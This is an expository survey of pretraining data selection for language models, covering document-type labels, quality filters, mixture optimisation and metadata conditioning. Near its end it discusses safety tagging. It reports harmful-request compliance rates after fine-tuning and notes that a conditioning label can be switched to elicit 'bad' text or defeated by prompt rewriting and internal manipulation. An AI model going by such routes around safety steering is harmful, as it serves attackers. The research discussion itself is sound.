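The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that Alibaba used to label more than 30 trillion tokens for properties such as educational value, field, domain and safety. The developers then used small proxy models to set the training mixture at the level of individual documents instead of whole sources. The report doesn't include document type among its examples of labels or give the mixture's proportions, so outsiders can't tell how much of any type the models saw.

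Nvidia, which makes the Nemotron models, has published a mixing method called Nemotron-CLIMB. Xu and colleagues list it among the methods that group documents with similar meanings. Wettig and colleagues' clusters followed topic much more closely than format, so such a method probably changes the mix of topics more than the mix of document types. The method's publication doesn't establish how Nvidia mixed the data for its released models.

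### When a document type is scarce

Supply can rule out the best mixture. If Nⱼ tokens of type j exist, the developer trains on R tokens, and no document may appear more than m times, the type's share can't exceed

wⱼ ≤ mNⱼ / R.

The limit tightens as the training run grows. Tutorials make up 3.6% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus, or 7.2 billion of 200 billion tokens. The joint mixture raises their share to 20.3%, which takes only 5.9 billion tokens in a 29-billion-token run. A 200-billion-token run on the same corpus would need 40.6 billion, so each tutorial would have to appear between five and six times. If tutorials were repeated no more than four times, which earlier studies found to do little harm, they could make up only 14.4% of the run, and the developer would have to use all of them, including the bad ones. Developers of large models therefore have less freedom to change the mixture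 than small experiments suggest.

Chen and colleagues found that the limit on repetition considerably changed the chosen mixture. As the limit rose from two passes to unlimited, the share of web pages about software development grew steadily while the share about literature shrank. Tighter limits had apparently made the search use literature in place of more useful text. They also found that the limit should apply when choosing the final mixture, not when drawing the random ones, because proxy models trained on unrealistic mixtures still help show how useful each part is.

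A developer can also create more of a scarce type by having a language model write it. Alibaba's team used earlier Qwen models to produce trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. Another option is to rewrite existing web pages. Models trained on pages rewritten as tutorials or FAQs can outperform models trained on curated web text.

Rewriting doesn't improve scores on every benchmark, however. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* compared the DCLM collection with text rewritten by six language models, including SmolLM2 and Llama 3.2. The rewritten text from all six gave higher scores on school science questions, MMLU and a reading comprehension test, but lower scores on HellaSwag (between 7.5 and 7.8 on the paper's scale, against 9.3 for DCLM) and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense (between 5.9 and 6.5, against 7.4). Natural how-to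 pages did especially well on HellaSwag and PIQA in the Turku experiment, so rewritten text may be a poor substitute for human-written tutorials. However, these scores compare generators rather than forms of text, and pages rewritten as tutorials might do better than other rewritten pages.

Model-written imitations are a poor substitute for some document types, such as forum threads. A real thread records how people with different knowledge misunderstand and correct each other. A thread written entirely by one model has the same layout but may contain little of that variety.

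### Benchmarks and real use

Henriksson and colleagues' phrase "different language use scenarios" could mean the situations in which people write, such as reviewing a restaurant, or the situations in which people will use the model. Register labels help to balance a corpus across writing situations almost by definition. A developer is more likely to care about how people will use the model, and balancing a corpus for those uses requires evidence about which documents make the model better at what its users want. The experiments described here measure that with benchmarks.

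A mixture that suits a benchmark can be wrong for the product. In the HellaSwag mixture that Wettig and colleagues' search produced, adult content has 2.5 times its natural share. With a different search, Baniecki and colleagues found a mixture for the same benchmark in which adult content is one of four topics at their maximum share. Both results indicate that such pages help a small model choose endings for everyday passages, but few companies would want a homework assistant trained on them. Neither search took this into account, because both were designed only to lower the loss.

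Averaging over many benchmarks still requires someone to decide how much each one counts. Chen and colleagues treated every subtask as a separate task, including the parts of MMLU and the versions of a coding test in different programming languages, so a skill had more influence on the mixture if its benchmark's makers had divided it into more subtasks. A developer with records of how people use an existing model could instead weight each task by how often it comes up, or by how much harm a bad answer would do.

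A developer also can't simply copy the proportions of users' requests into the corpus. About 60% of Wettig and colleagues' web text consists of personal blogs, product pages, news articles, comment sections and lists of a site's content. These proportions reflect what people and businesses publish, but much of what people might ask a chatbot to write is private. Neither the CORE scheme nor WebOrganizer has a category for work emails, for example. A model can also draw on several document types to answer a single request. To explain why a boiler is leaking, it could use what it learned from repair guides, forum threads and manufacturers' support pages.

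The proxy-model method can avoid this mismatch because the target doesn't have to use the same categories as the corpus. A company building an email assistant could collect a few thousand good emails, measure each proxy model's loss on them, and use the regression to estimate which formats reduce that loss. The formats that help might be surprising, as opinion text was in the Turku experiment.

Besides running benchmarks, Olmo 3's developers, Ettinger and colleagues, measured how well their models predict the harder words in two collections of chats. One of these, WildChat, contains conversations between real users and a chatbot. This test is closer to actual use than a multiple-choice test, but a model can score well on WildChat by imitating the chatbot's style, whether or not the chatbot's answers helped anyone. The developers had also used both collections as examples of good text when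 training their quality filter. A model trained on the filtered data would therefore probably predict chats well, even if users gained nothing.

Developers can also fit a model to its intended use after pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer pairs and chats out of the first training stage and added them in a later stage of 100 billion tokens, less than a fiftieth as long. They did so partly because such text is too scarce to matter among trillions of tokens, and partly because it affects benchmark scores so much that it can hide the effects of other data. If a short final stage can teach a model to answer in the form its users want, the mix of web documents matters mainly for the knowledge and skills that a short stage can't supply.

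## Whether document types add anything to quality scores

Quality filters already change the mix of document types, so labels add something only if a deliberately chosen mix gives better results than the one the filter produces. In experiments by Wettig and colleagues, combining a chosen mix of topics and formats with two widely used filters raised average benchmark scores by one to two points, with the largest gains on tests of everyday situations. They didn't test a filter with formats alone, so it is uncertain how much of the gain comes from document type.

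### How the two filters work

To build FineWeb-Edu, researchers asked Llama 3 70B, a large open model, to rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. The instructions, reproduced in *The FineWeb Datasets*, add one point at a time: the first for any basic information on an educational topic, the third for coherently introducing ideas from a school curriculum, and the fifth for being perfectly suited to teaching at school. The instructions also describe good pages partly by type, comparing them to textbook chapters and tutorials. The researchers aimed the ratings at school level so that Llama wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers.

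They then trained a small model to predict Llama's ratings and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. The pages that scored at least 3 contained 1.3 trillion tokens. A 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on these pages scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on the ARC science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on FineWeb.

DCLM's filter, DCLM-fasttext, learns from examples instead of ratings. *DataComp-LM* describes training a simple classifier to tell about 200,000 good examples from as many random web pages. The good examples were instructions with model-written answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the top-scoring 10% of pages scored 41.0 on a normalised average of 22 tasks. With Wikipedia articles as the good examples, the score was 35.7. Keeping 20% of pages instead of 10% lowered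 the score less, to 38.7, so the choice of good examples mattered more than the strictness of the filter.

A classifier of this kind doesn't simply choose the pages most like its good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal one ranks each page x by the ratio

r(x) = p_good(x) / p_web(x),

where p_good(x) is the probability of the page among the good examples and p_web(x) is its probability in ordinary web text. A page therefore scores well by being typical of the good examples and unusual for the web. When they made such filters stricter, benchmark scores generally rose, but the models often got worse at predicting the good examples themselves. They conclude that the filters work largely by removing bad text.

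The ratio also shows how a preference for certain document types enters the score. If each page belongs to one type t, then

r(x) = [P_good(t) / P_web(t)] × [p_good(x | t) / p_web(x | t)].

The first factor is the same for every page of a type, while the second varies among pages of that type. Suppose question-and-answer pages make up 40% of the good examples but 1% of the web. The first factor then gives every such page a fortyfold advantage, whether or not its answers are good.

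### The mixture that a filter implies

Wettig and colleagues used each filter to select 30 billion tokens from their 200-billion-token corpus, then counted the formats of the selected pages to find the filter's implicit mixture. The table shows each format's percentage share. The last column gives the mixture they had chosen for MMLU and HellaSwag.

| Format | Natural share | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext | Chosen mixture |
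|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 4.5 |
| Knowledge article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 20.3 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 16.9 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
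| Q&A forum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

FineWeb-Edu quadruples the share of knowledge articles, such as encyclopedia entries, and more than triples the share of academic writing, even though its ratings were meant to stay at school level. DCLM-fasttext triples the share of Q&A forums and raises that of comment sections by half, as expected from its conversational examples. It also cuts the share of news by more than half, which fits the suspicion in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* that such filters treat news as low quality. But the chosen mixture contains even less news, so the cut may not hurt performance on these benchmarks.

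Both filters raise the share of tutorials, but nowhere near the 20% in the chosen mixture.

### Setting the shares before applying the filter

When a developer sets each domain's share first and then applies the filter within it, the filter's strictness varies by domain. If a domain has a natural share p and a chosen share w, and the developer needs R tokens from a corpus of N, the fraction of the domain to keep is

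k = (w / p) × (R / N).

Selecting 30 billion tokens from 200 billion keeps 15% of the pool. If Wettig and colleagues had set shares for formats alone, they would have kept the best 5% of news articles, 13% of personal blogs, 85% of tutorials and 94% of academic writing. The filter would have kept mediocre tutorials while rejecting fairly good news articles. It would also have rejected very little academic writing, the format the mixture raises most.

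In the actual experiment they set shares for topics and formats together. Again, they trained 1.4-billion-parameter models, one for each column of results below.

| Benchmark | No filter or mixture | FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb-Edu with mixture | DCLM-fasttext | DCLM-fasttext with mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.3 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 33.4 | 33.8 |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 56.0 | 62.5 | 59.0 | 63.1 |
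| PIQA | 71.3 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 70.5 | 74.3 |
| WinoGrande | 56.1 | 57.7 | 57.1 | 58.8 | 57.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 59.0 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 62.7 |
| SIQA | 49.9 | 47.9 | 49.4 | 50.7 | 49.8 |
| ARC Easy | 62.2 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 73.4 |
| ARC Challenge | 34.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 39.8 | 42.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.2 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 47.8 |
| Average | 51.6 | 54.2 | 56.2 | 55.1 | 56.1 |

The HellaSwag results show why it can help to separate the mixture from the filter. FineWeb-Edu alone scored 56.0%, worse than unfiltered text. The mixture scored 60.1% with randomly chosen pages and 62.5% when combined with FineWeb-Edu. Within a suitable mixture, educational pages were better training text for HellaSwag than random ones. The filter apparently did harm by selecting too few pages of some kinds, such as tutorials and pages about hobbies.

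The evidence for the mixture is weaker on the other benchmarks. MMLU was one of its two targets but hardly changed, presumably because both filters already select text that helps with exam questions. With DCLM-fasttext, HellaSwag and PIQA account for nearly all of the gain. The other seven benchmarks rose by only 0.2 points on average, and four of them fell. With FineWeb-Edu, those seven rose by 1.1 points. On the 22-task average, the mixture added 0.7 points to FineWeb-Edu and 0.8 to DCLM-fasttext.

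The benefits of the mixture and the filters also overlap. The mixture alone gained 3.0 points over unfiltered text and DCLM-fasttext alone gained 3.5, but together they gained 4.5. This may be partly because a filter can't remove much from a domain where the developer needs nearly every page. A larger corpus would let it remove more.

Adding whole respected sources by hand is less successful and can make well-filtered text worse. *DataComp-LM* tried replacing a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. This lowered the 22-task average by 1.2 points for text selected by the DCLM-fasttext quality filter, but raised it by 2.2 points for C4, which has no such filter. The researchers copied the proportions from earlier models, so a different mixture might do better.

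For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a curve for each topic. The curve sets how many times to use a document based on its quality rank, and the area under it determines how much text the topic contributes. Their example curve leaves out the worst 40% of pages and uses the best 5% seven times. They first chose the topic shares using DCLM's already filtered text. Compared with that text's natural proportions, the new shares improved the average loss of a billion-parameter model by 0.056 bits per byte but made 13 of 54 tasks worse. This is further evidence that a mixture can improve on a quality filter, although the mixture was of topics rather than document types.

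### Copying the mixture without the scores

Wettig and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They kept each domain's share of a filter's selection but filled it with random pages from that domain. If the filter works only by changing the mixture of domains, the random pages should do just as well. The table shows how much of each filter's gain over unfiltered text the random pages recovered.

| What the researchers copied | FineWeb-Edu, MMLU | FineWeb-Edu, average | DCLM-fasttext, MMLU | DCLM-fasttext, average |
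|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic shares | 55% | 29% | 41% | 9% |
| Format shares | 63% | 33% | 35% | 16% |
| Both | 73% | 84% | 56% | 35% |

On these benchmarks, most of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's quality score appears to come from its preference for certain topics and formats. A developer could get 84% of the average gain by matching that preference, without using the score to choose between, for example, two encyclopedia articles on the same topic. The gain from DCLM-fasttext depends much more on which pages it picks within each domain.

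Document type alone recovered far less than 84%. Copying FineWeb-Edu's format shares recovered a third of its average gain, and doing the same for DCLM-fasttext recovered a sixth. These percentages are less precise than they look, because FineWeb-Edu's whole gain was 2.6 points. If chance moved one model's average by 0.3 points, the 84% would change by about 12 percentage points.

The random pages also reduced the model's ability to predict ordinary web text less than FineWeb-Edu did. Wettig and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on ordinary web pages held back from training. It was 12.1 for the model trained on unfiltered text, 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu, and 12.9 with random pages in FineWeb-Edu's mixture. Copying the mixture therefore gave most of the benchmark gain with less than a third of the increase in perplexity.

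The part of DCLM-fasttext's gain that the mixture can't reproduce could come from choosing finer types of document than the 24 formats distinguish, and not necessarily from quality such as correct spelling or accurate facts. For example, a comment section may contain patient explanations or a string of jokes, and a filter trained on simple explanations would probably prefer the explanations. A scheme with more formats might then recover more of the gain.

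An experiment by Nait Saada and colleagues gives another reason not to equate a high score with clean text. They reasoned that if one set of text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean set might do better even at predicting the dirty one, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly happened when they made text dirtier by shuffling the words in some documents, but it didn't happen consistently when they divided text by a quality classifier's scores. They conclude that such a classifier mostly measures similarity in style or subject, and that its selections are useful because they suit the benchmarks.

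### Named categories compared with clusters

A developer who only wants a better mixture could skip labels and have a program group similar pages. Wettig and colleagues did this by representing each page as a list of numbers and using k-means, which repeatedly assigns each page to the nearest of a fixed number of group centres. The resulting 24 clusters mostly followed topic. Using 576 clusters instead did little to reveal document types, since it changed the normalised mutual information with topic and with format by no more than 0.03.

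Even so, clusters again did about as well as formats when the researchers optimized the data mixture for HellaSwag alone. Clusters raised the HellaSwag score to 61.0% and formats raised it to 60.6%, and both averaged 52.7% over the nine benchmarks. But only named formats let a developer see at a glance that a filter has halved the share of comment sections or quadrupled the share of encyclopedia articles.

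Wettig and colleagues didn't test clusters combined with a quality filter, so labels may not be necessary for the gain of one to two points. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) reports a similar gain from using links between websites. Its method takes half the text from sites at the centre of the web's network of links and half from sites at the edge, using DCLM-fasttext to pick good pages from both. In billion-parameter models, the filter alone improved on random selection by 2.5%, and the combination by 4%. The two papers used different benchmarks, so their gains aren't directly comparable. But part of the benefit may come from forcing a filter to select more varied text, whichever categories the developer uses.

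### Datasets made by filtering on labels

Labels can also replace a specialised classifier when a developer wants text on one subject. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* tested this with simple database queries, such as one for medical pages that contain reasoning and are technically correct. The researchers trained 2.3-billion-parameter models on 320 billion tokens of general text or a mixture of text and code, then on another 80 billion tokens that included the dataset under test. In the table, the first three rows are subsets of MMLU and the last is GSM8K, a test of school maths problems.

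| Test | DCLM's filtered text | Labels only | Labels and DCLM score | Another curated dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 32.0% | 29.0% | 47.0% | 27.7% (OpenCoder) |
| Medicine | 31.0% | 29.5% | 39.2% | 25.7% (TheBlueScrubs) |
| Science and engineering | 27.7% | 29.1% | 34.5% | 26.7% (FineWeb-Edu) |
| School maths | 4.8% | 21.3% | Not tested | 26.4% (FineMath) |

On the three MMLU subsets, pages chosen by labels alone did about as well as DCLM's general text, and the large gains came only when the researchers added the DCLM score. The medicine and science rows give the best comparison because the researchers applied the score to the same labelled pages. In computer science they also loosened the label filter, which made the set almost four times as large, so the jump to 47.0% can't be due to the score alone. Pages chosen by labels alone may also have taught the models facts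 that the tests failed to detect, since guessing would give 25%. On two code-writing tests, no dataset was clearly better than the others.

In mathematics, filtering by label alone brought a large improvement but didn't match FineMath, whose makers used a special extraction tool and a maths classifier. Labels can't restore formulas damaged during extraction. The maths label may also be too narrow, because it covers only 61.9% of FineMath's pages, and many of the rest are about physics or economics. Running FineMath's classifier on just the 116 million pages labelled as maths raised the GSM8K score from 21.3% to 22.4%. This extra step took little compute because filtering by label had already removed more than 99% of the corpus.

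These experiments show that labels and scores can work well together, but they provide little evidence about document type by itself. The queries also selected pages by subject, depth of reasoning and technical correctness, and the researchers didn't train models with document type removed from the query.

### One score or several

To support their case against a single quality score, Idahl and colleagues used propella-1 to check 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers in Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's web collection. Higher tiers had better writing and denser information on average, but the top tier still contained marketing, incomplete pages and text with little information.

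They also found that 21.4% of German text from PDF files was rated excellent, against 2.4% of German web pages. One collection pipeline produced text that differed considerably in quality and commercial bias across six languages. They argue that developers need a separate threshold for each language, much as Wettig and colleagues' method sets one for each domain.

None of this shows that selecting text with several scores produces better models than selecting it with one. Some of the flagged pages in Nemotron-CC's top tier may still be useful for training, and propella-1 may have mislabeled others. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't trained a model on text selected with their labels, and call this the most important next step. For now, the 18 properties are most clearly useful when a developer has a reason to exclude certain text regardless of its effect on benchmarks. For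 example, a developer building a shopping assistant might want to keep advertising out of its training text.

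## Showing the label to the model during training

Metadata conditioning keeps every document in the corpus and puts its label before the text during training. In the available experiments, web addresses and very detailed labels let models learn the same amount from less text. Broad topic and format labels did not, but they gave some control over what the finished model writes. Tagging toxic sentences greatly reduced the toxicity of a model's output, but the model had still learned from those sentences and could sometimes reproduce what it had learned.

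### One document with and without a label

The table shows the same line from a recipe in both forms.

| | Text the model reads | Tokens that count towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Without a label | Fry the smoked pork, then pour in the eggs. | All of them |
| With a label | Format: Tutorial. Fry the smoked pork, then pour in the eggs. | Those from "Fry" onwards |

In most versions of the method, the model reads the label but gets no credit for predicting it. If c is the label and x₁, …, xₙ are the document's tokens, training minimises

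L = −Σ_t log p(x_t | c, x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain what the label changes. Suppose a corpus mixes text from Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without labels has to guess the source f from the words so far, so its prediction is a weighted average:

p(x_t | x_{<t}) = Σ_f p(x_t | x_{<t}, f) p(f | x_{<t}).

Without a label, the model has to infer a document's source from its text. A few sentences in the style of Reddit make it assign a higher probability to Reddit as the source and continue in that style. If the model is trained with labels, it can read the source from the label instead, and whoever supplies the label after training can choose which source the model imitates.

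Keskar and colleagues introduced the method for large models in *CTRL* (2019), where they called the labels control codes. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) describes CTRL as a model with 1.6 billion parameters and around 50 codes, including one for reviews that a user could combine with a high or low rating. Other codes stood for a source, such as "Opinion" and "Thought", which *BOLD* (2021) traces to two Reddit forums, one for debating people's views and one for passing thoughts. Some of the codes worked much like document-type labels, although they came from the structure of the data and not from a classifier. CTRL always needed a code, which is inconvenient for a general-purpose model.

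### Saving data with web addresses

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, removed the need to supply a label when using the model. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's name, such as "en.wikipedia.org", in front of each document. For the last 10%, they used plain documents so that the model would also work without the name. When tested without website names, this model averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training and 50.3% for a model that saw the names throughout training.

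These models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens from the DCLM collection. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so training with the addresses took a third less data. Gao and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so a gain of one point could be partly chance. However, they also found gains in models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and with two other web collections. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 80 billion tokens, which is very little for its size.

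The addresses seem to help the model by marking which documents belong together, especially if the groups are small. They don't seem to need to be meaningful, since replacing each one with a random string still gave an average of 56.7%. Short topics written by a language model, such as "Technology leader biography", gave 56.6%, but writing them took about as much computing as training the model itself. The ending of the address alone, such as "org", gave 56.2%.

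Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may learn which groups are most useful and give them more weight, in which case labels would have some of the same effect as reweighting. Or it may organise what it learns better. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

### Which labels speed up training

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They labelled the text with its full web address, an educational score, or WebOrganizer's topic and format together, and left the label blank for 10% of the text. With five worked examples per question, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% on nine benchmarks, against 46.7% for a model trained without labels. It matched that model's final score after 60 billion tokens. Educational scores (46.6%) and topic and format labels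 (46.7%) brought no improvement, and adding topic and format to the address removed the benefit of the address.

They also tried Gao and colleagues' two-phase method and got 46.7%, no better than ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models or testing software may explain why their result differed. Both groups found that addresses can help, but how much they help evidently depends on details that neither group has identified.

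*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, changed part of the conclusion. It kept the same setup but added more detailed labels. It also tried placing the label after the document and counting it in the loss, so that the model had to predict the label from the text.

| Label | Average with label in front | Average with label at the end |
|---|---|---|
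| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Educational score, three levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Educational score, two digits | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| WebOrganizer topic and format | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format in a language model's own words | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Five new tokens with no meaning | 47.1% | Not tested |

WebOrganizer's labels made no difference in either position, but free-form descriptions of topic and format helped in both. With the free-form description in front, the model needed 20% less text to match ordinary training. Document type may therefore be useful to a model if the categories are much finer than WebOrganizer's 24 formats. But the researchers varied topic and format together, so the benefit could come mostly from the finer topics.

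The last row of the table is a reason not to attribute all of a label's benefit to its content. The five meaningless tokens were the same for every document, yet they produced more than half the gain of the free-form labels. The researchers found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with a document's quality, so the model may have used them to store its own estimate of that quality.

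The corpus may also put broad labels at a disadvantage. FineWeb-Edu excludes pages that score low on educational value, which leaves only three levels of the coarse score and probably less varied formats than an unfiltered crawl. Neither study tested type labels on a more varied corpus.

Some developers already use broad labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training an open model with each document's content type (such as code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source placed before the text. At first, the model also had to predict these labels. The developers later stopped counting them in the loss, assuming the model had learned to use them.

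### When labels make a model worse

In the comparison of labels, web addresses helped only when the questions came with worked examples. Without examples, the model trained with addresses scored 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary model. A study of artificial languages offers an explanation.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sequences of symbols from 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. During training, half of the sequences came with a label that revealed one, three or all five of the choices. The researchers then gave each model the start of a sequence without a label and checked whether it completed the sequence grammatically.

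| Choices the label revealed | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

To continue a prompt x without a label, a model in effect has to consider each possible label j:

p(y | x) = Σ_j p(y | x, j) p(j | x).

Training with labels makes it easier for a model to learn how text of a known kind continues. But the model gets less practice at working out what kind of text it is reading, because the label usually provides the answer. When the prompt is long, the kind is easy to identify and the model benefits from having learned each kind better, but it guesses the kind badly from a short prompt. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by trying to identify the grammar from the models' internal activity. After five symbols, they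 were much less accurate with the models trained with detailed labels.

No such collapse occurs with real web text. Without worked examples, the model trained with topic and format labels averaged 46.3% and the one trained with educational scores averaged 45.8%, both slightly below ordinary training, though each figure comes from a single model. It is usually much easier to identify a document's type from one natural sentence than a grammar from five symbols. Still, many chatbot requests are short, so developers who use labels should test the model on both short and long prompts.

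### Choosing a label at use time

Labels that don't speed up training can still be useful for controlling the trained model. Fan and colleagues chose a suitable topic and format for each benchmark and put these labels before the questions, which raised the average score of their model trained with such labels from 46.7% to 47.5%. Gao and colleagues did the same with web addresses, some of them invented. On CommonsenseQA, without worked examples, their model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

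A developer can also exaggerate a label's effect. At each step, the model assigns a score to every possible next token. If s₀ is the score without the label and s_c the score with it, the developer uses

s = s₀ + γ(s_c − s₀).

The model ignores the label when γ is 0, uses it normally when γ is 1, and follows it more strongly when γ is larger. Fan and colleagues had models continue prompts about health, and GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 10. For the model trained on such labels, adding "Topic: Health, Format: Knowledge Article" raised the grade from 8.01 to 8.26, and setting γ to 1.5 raised it further to 9.07. An ordinary model's grade fell from 7.75 to 7.66 with the same label and γ.

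The grades don't separate format from topic, so they can't be used to determine how much control a document type gives by itself. Strong steering can also make the output factually wrong. With the label "Topic: Fashion & Beauty, Format: Personal Blog" and γ at 4, the model generated text saying that Julius Caesar was assassinated because he wore too much jewellery.

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested how much of the control comes from training with labels and how much from supplying information later, using news articles labelled by address, country and continent. They asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures, and counted how often a model shifted towards the right answer for each of two countries. A 3-billion-parameter model trained without labels did so for 21.4% of question pairs when the prompt named the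 country and continent. Training with labels raised this to 24.1%, so most of the effect came from naming the place in the prompt. Labels also couldn't make up for missing text. When the researchers left a continent out of the training data, models predicted its news worse whether or not they had labels.

Castillo and colleagues used much more detailed labels than document types. They described each short stretch of text with features from a set of 844, taken from another model's internal activity, and fed these features to the model they were training through a separate channel that ordinary text can't alter. Steering the model with these features mostly survived when automated attackers rewrote prompts to undo it, while steering by written instructions was much more fragile. But the model scored somewhat lower on benchmarks than a similar model, which the researchers attribute to repeated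 training text. Labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computing as the training itself.

### Tagging undesirable text instead of deleting it

A label can also mark text that the model should learn about but not imitate. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a toxicity classifier to put a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens of text. After training, they had the model generate text starting from the "good" marker. The average toxicity of the output, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary training. Tagging also led to less toxic output than deleting the most toxic documents did, and it preserved more of the model's general ability.

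The same classifier tagged the sentences and graded the output, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what that classifier detects. The model also had only 124 million parameters. When another language model searched for prompts that would provoke toxic replies, toxicity kept rising over ten rounds without levelling off, although it stayed well below the ordinary model's.

Korbak and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences containing names, phone numbers and other personal information. The rate of such details in the output was 0.0013 per character with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half of training, and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth. The markers seem to work better the earlier the model sees them.

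Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a similar effect of timing in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They inserted a warning tag at random positions in unsafe text, about one for every 20 tokens. When the finished model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. After further training on harmless maths problems, which often weakens safety training, the model that had seen the tag in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for a model that had seen it only in later fine-tuning.

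Timing probably doesn't explain that whole gap. The 8% model apparently also trained on harmful text rewritten as educational material, examples of refusals, and moral lessons. With those additions but no tag, the figure was 20%, so the tag and the search that uses it seem to account for about 12 percentage points.

### The model still learns the text

Keeping undesirable text can make a model easier to control. When Maini and colleagues trained only on the safest pages, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 38.8% to 43.8%, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise harmful text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) mixed posts from 4chan into a clean corpus. Models trained on more of these posts were more toxic, but their output was less toxic once the researchers steered them away from toxicity. A model that has seen insults can also help moderators find them.

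The drawback is that a label which turns a behaviour off can also turn it on, so someone who can choose the label can ask for "bad" text instead of "good". A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop users from changing the label, but not once people have downloaded the model. Even the separate channel in Castillo and colleagues' model gave little extra protection against attackers who changed the model's internal activity directly.

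How much this matters depends on the text. An occasional insult from a model that someone has deliberately provoked does limited harm, so tagging seems reasonable for insulting text. Deletion is safer for private details such as phone numbers, because a single successful attempt to extract one is enough to expose it. Korbak and colleagues counted how often personal details appeared in the output, which doesn't establish whether an attacker could recover a particular person's number.

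None of these experiments used a document-type label to reduce toxicity. The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, whose model produced much less toxic text when they put "en.wikipedia.org" before the prompt. That address indicates a type of document, but also particular subjects and strict editing rules. A type label would probably control toxicity less well than Korbak and colleagues' markers, because it covers a whole page and they found that marking individual sentences worked substantially better than marking whole documents.

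## Filtering toxic text by document type

Dropping the document types that contain the most toxic text would also discard a lot of good text, because even a type with several times the average rate of toxic documents is mostly harmless. In the one study that allows a comparison, scoring each document for toxicity reduced toxic output more than dropping whole sources did, and it removed less text. Document type may be more useful for deciding how strict a toxicity filter should be, but no one seems to have trained a model to test this.

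### What a toxicity score measures

In most of this research, "toxic" means that a classifier gave the text a high score. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw trained it on online forum comments that annotators had checked for obscenity, insults, threats and hostility towards identity groups. It scores text from 0 to 1 by how likely the text is to be toxic, and its documentation recommends a threshold from 0.3 to 0.9. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) relied on this score in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* but cautioned that it mislabels some neutral text and reflects its annotators' values.

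A court report or a novel may quote a slur that a forum post uses as an attack. A classifier trained on forum comments has had few examples from which to learn the difference.

Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, found toxicity hard to classify in books and newspapers mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. In one newspaper collection, the word "bitch" always referred to a female dog or another animal. An existing classifier gave higher scores to text with many capital letters and was sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". They built their own classifier with a scale from 0 to 3, on which objective descriptions of violence or stereotypes should score 0. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes DeepMind's Gopher model, also reports raised Perspective toxicity scores for code from GitHub and suggests that they reflect classifier uncertainty about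 unfamiliar material.

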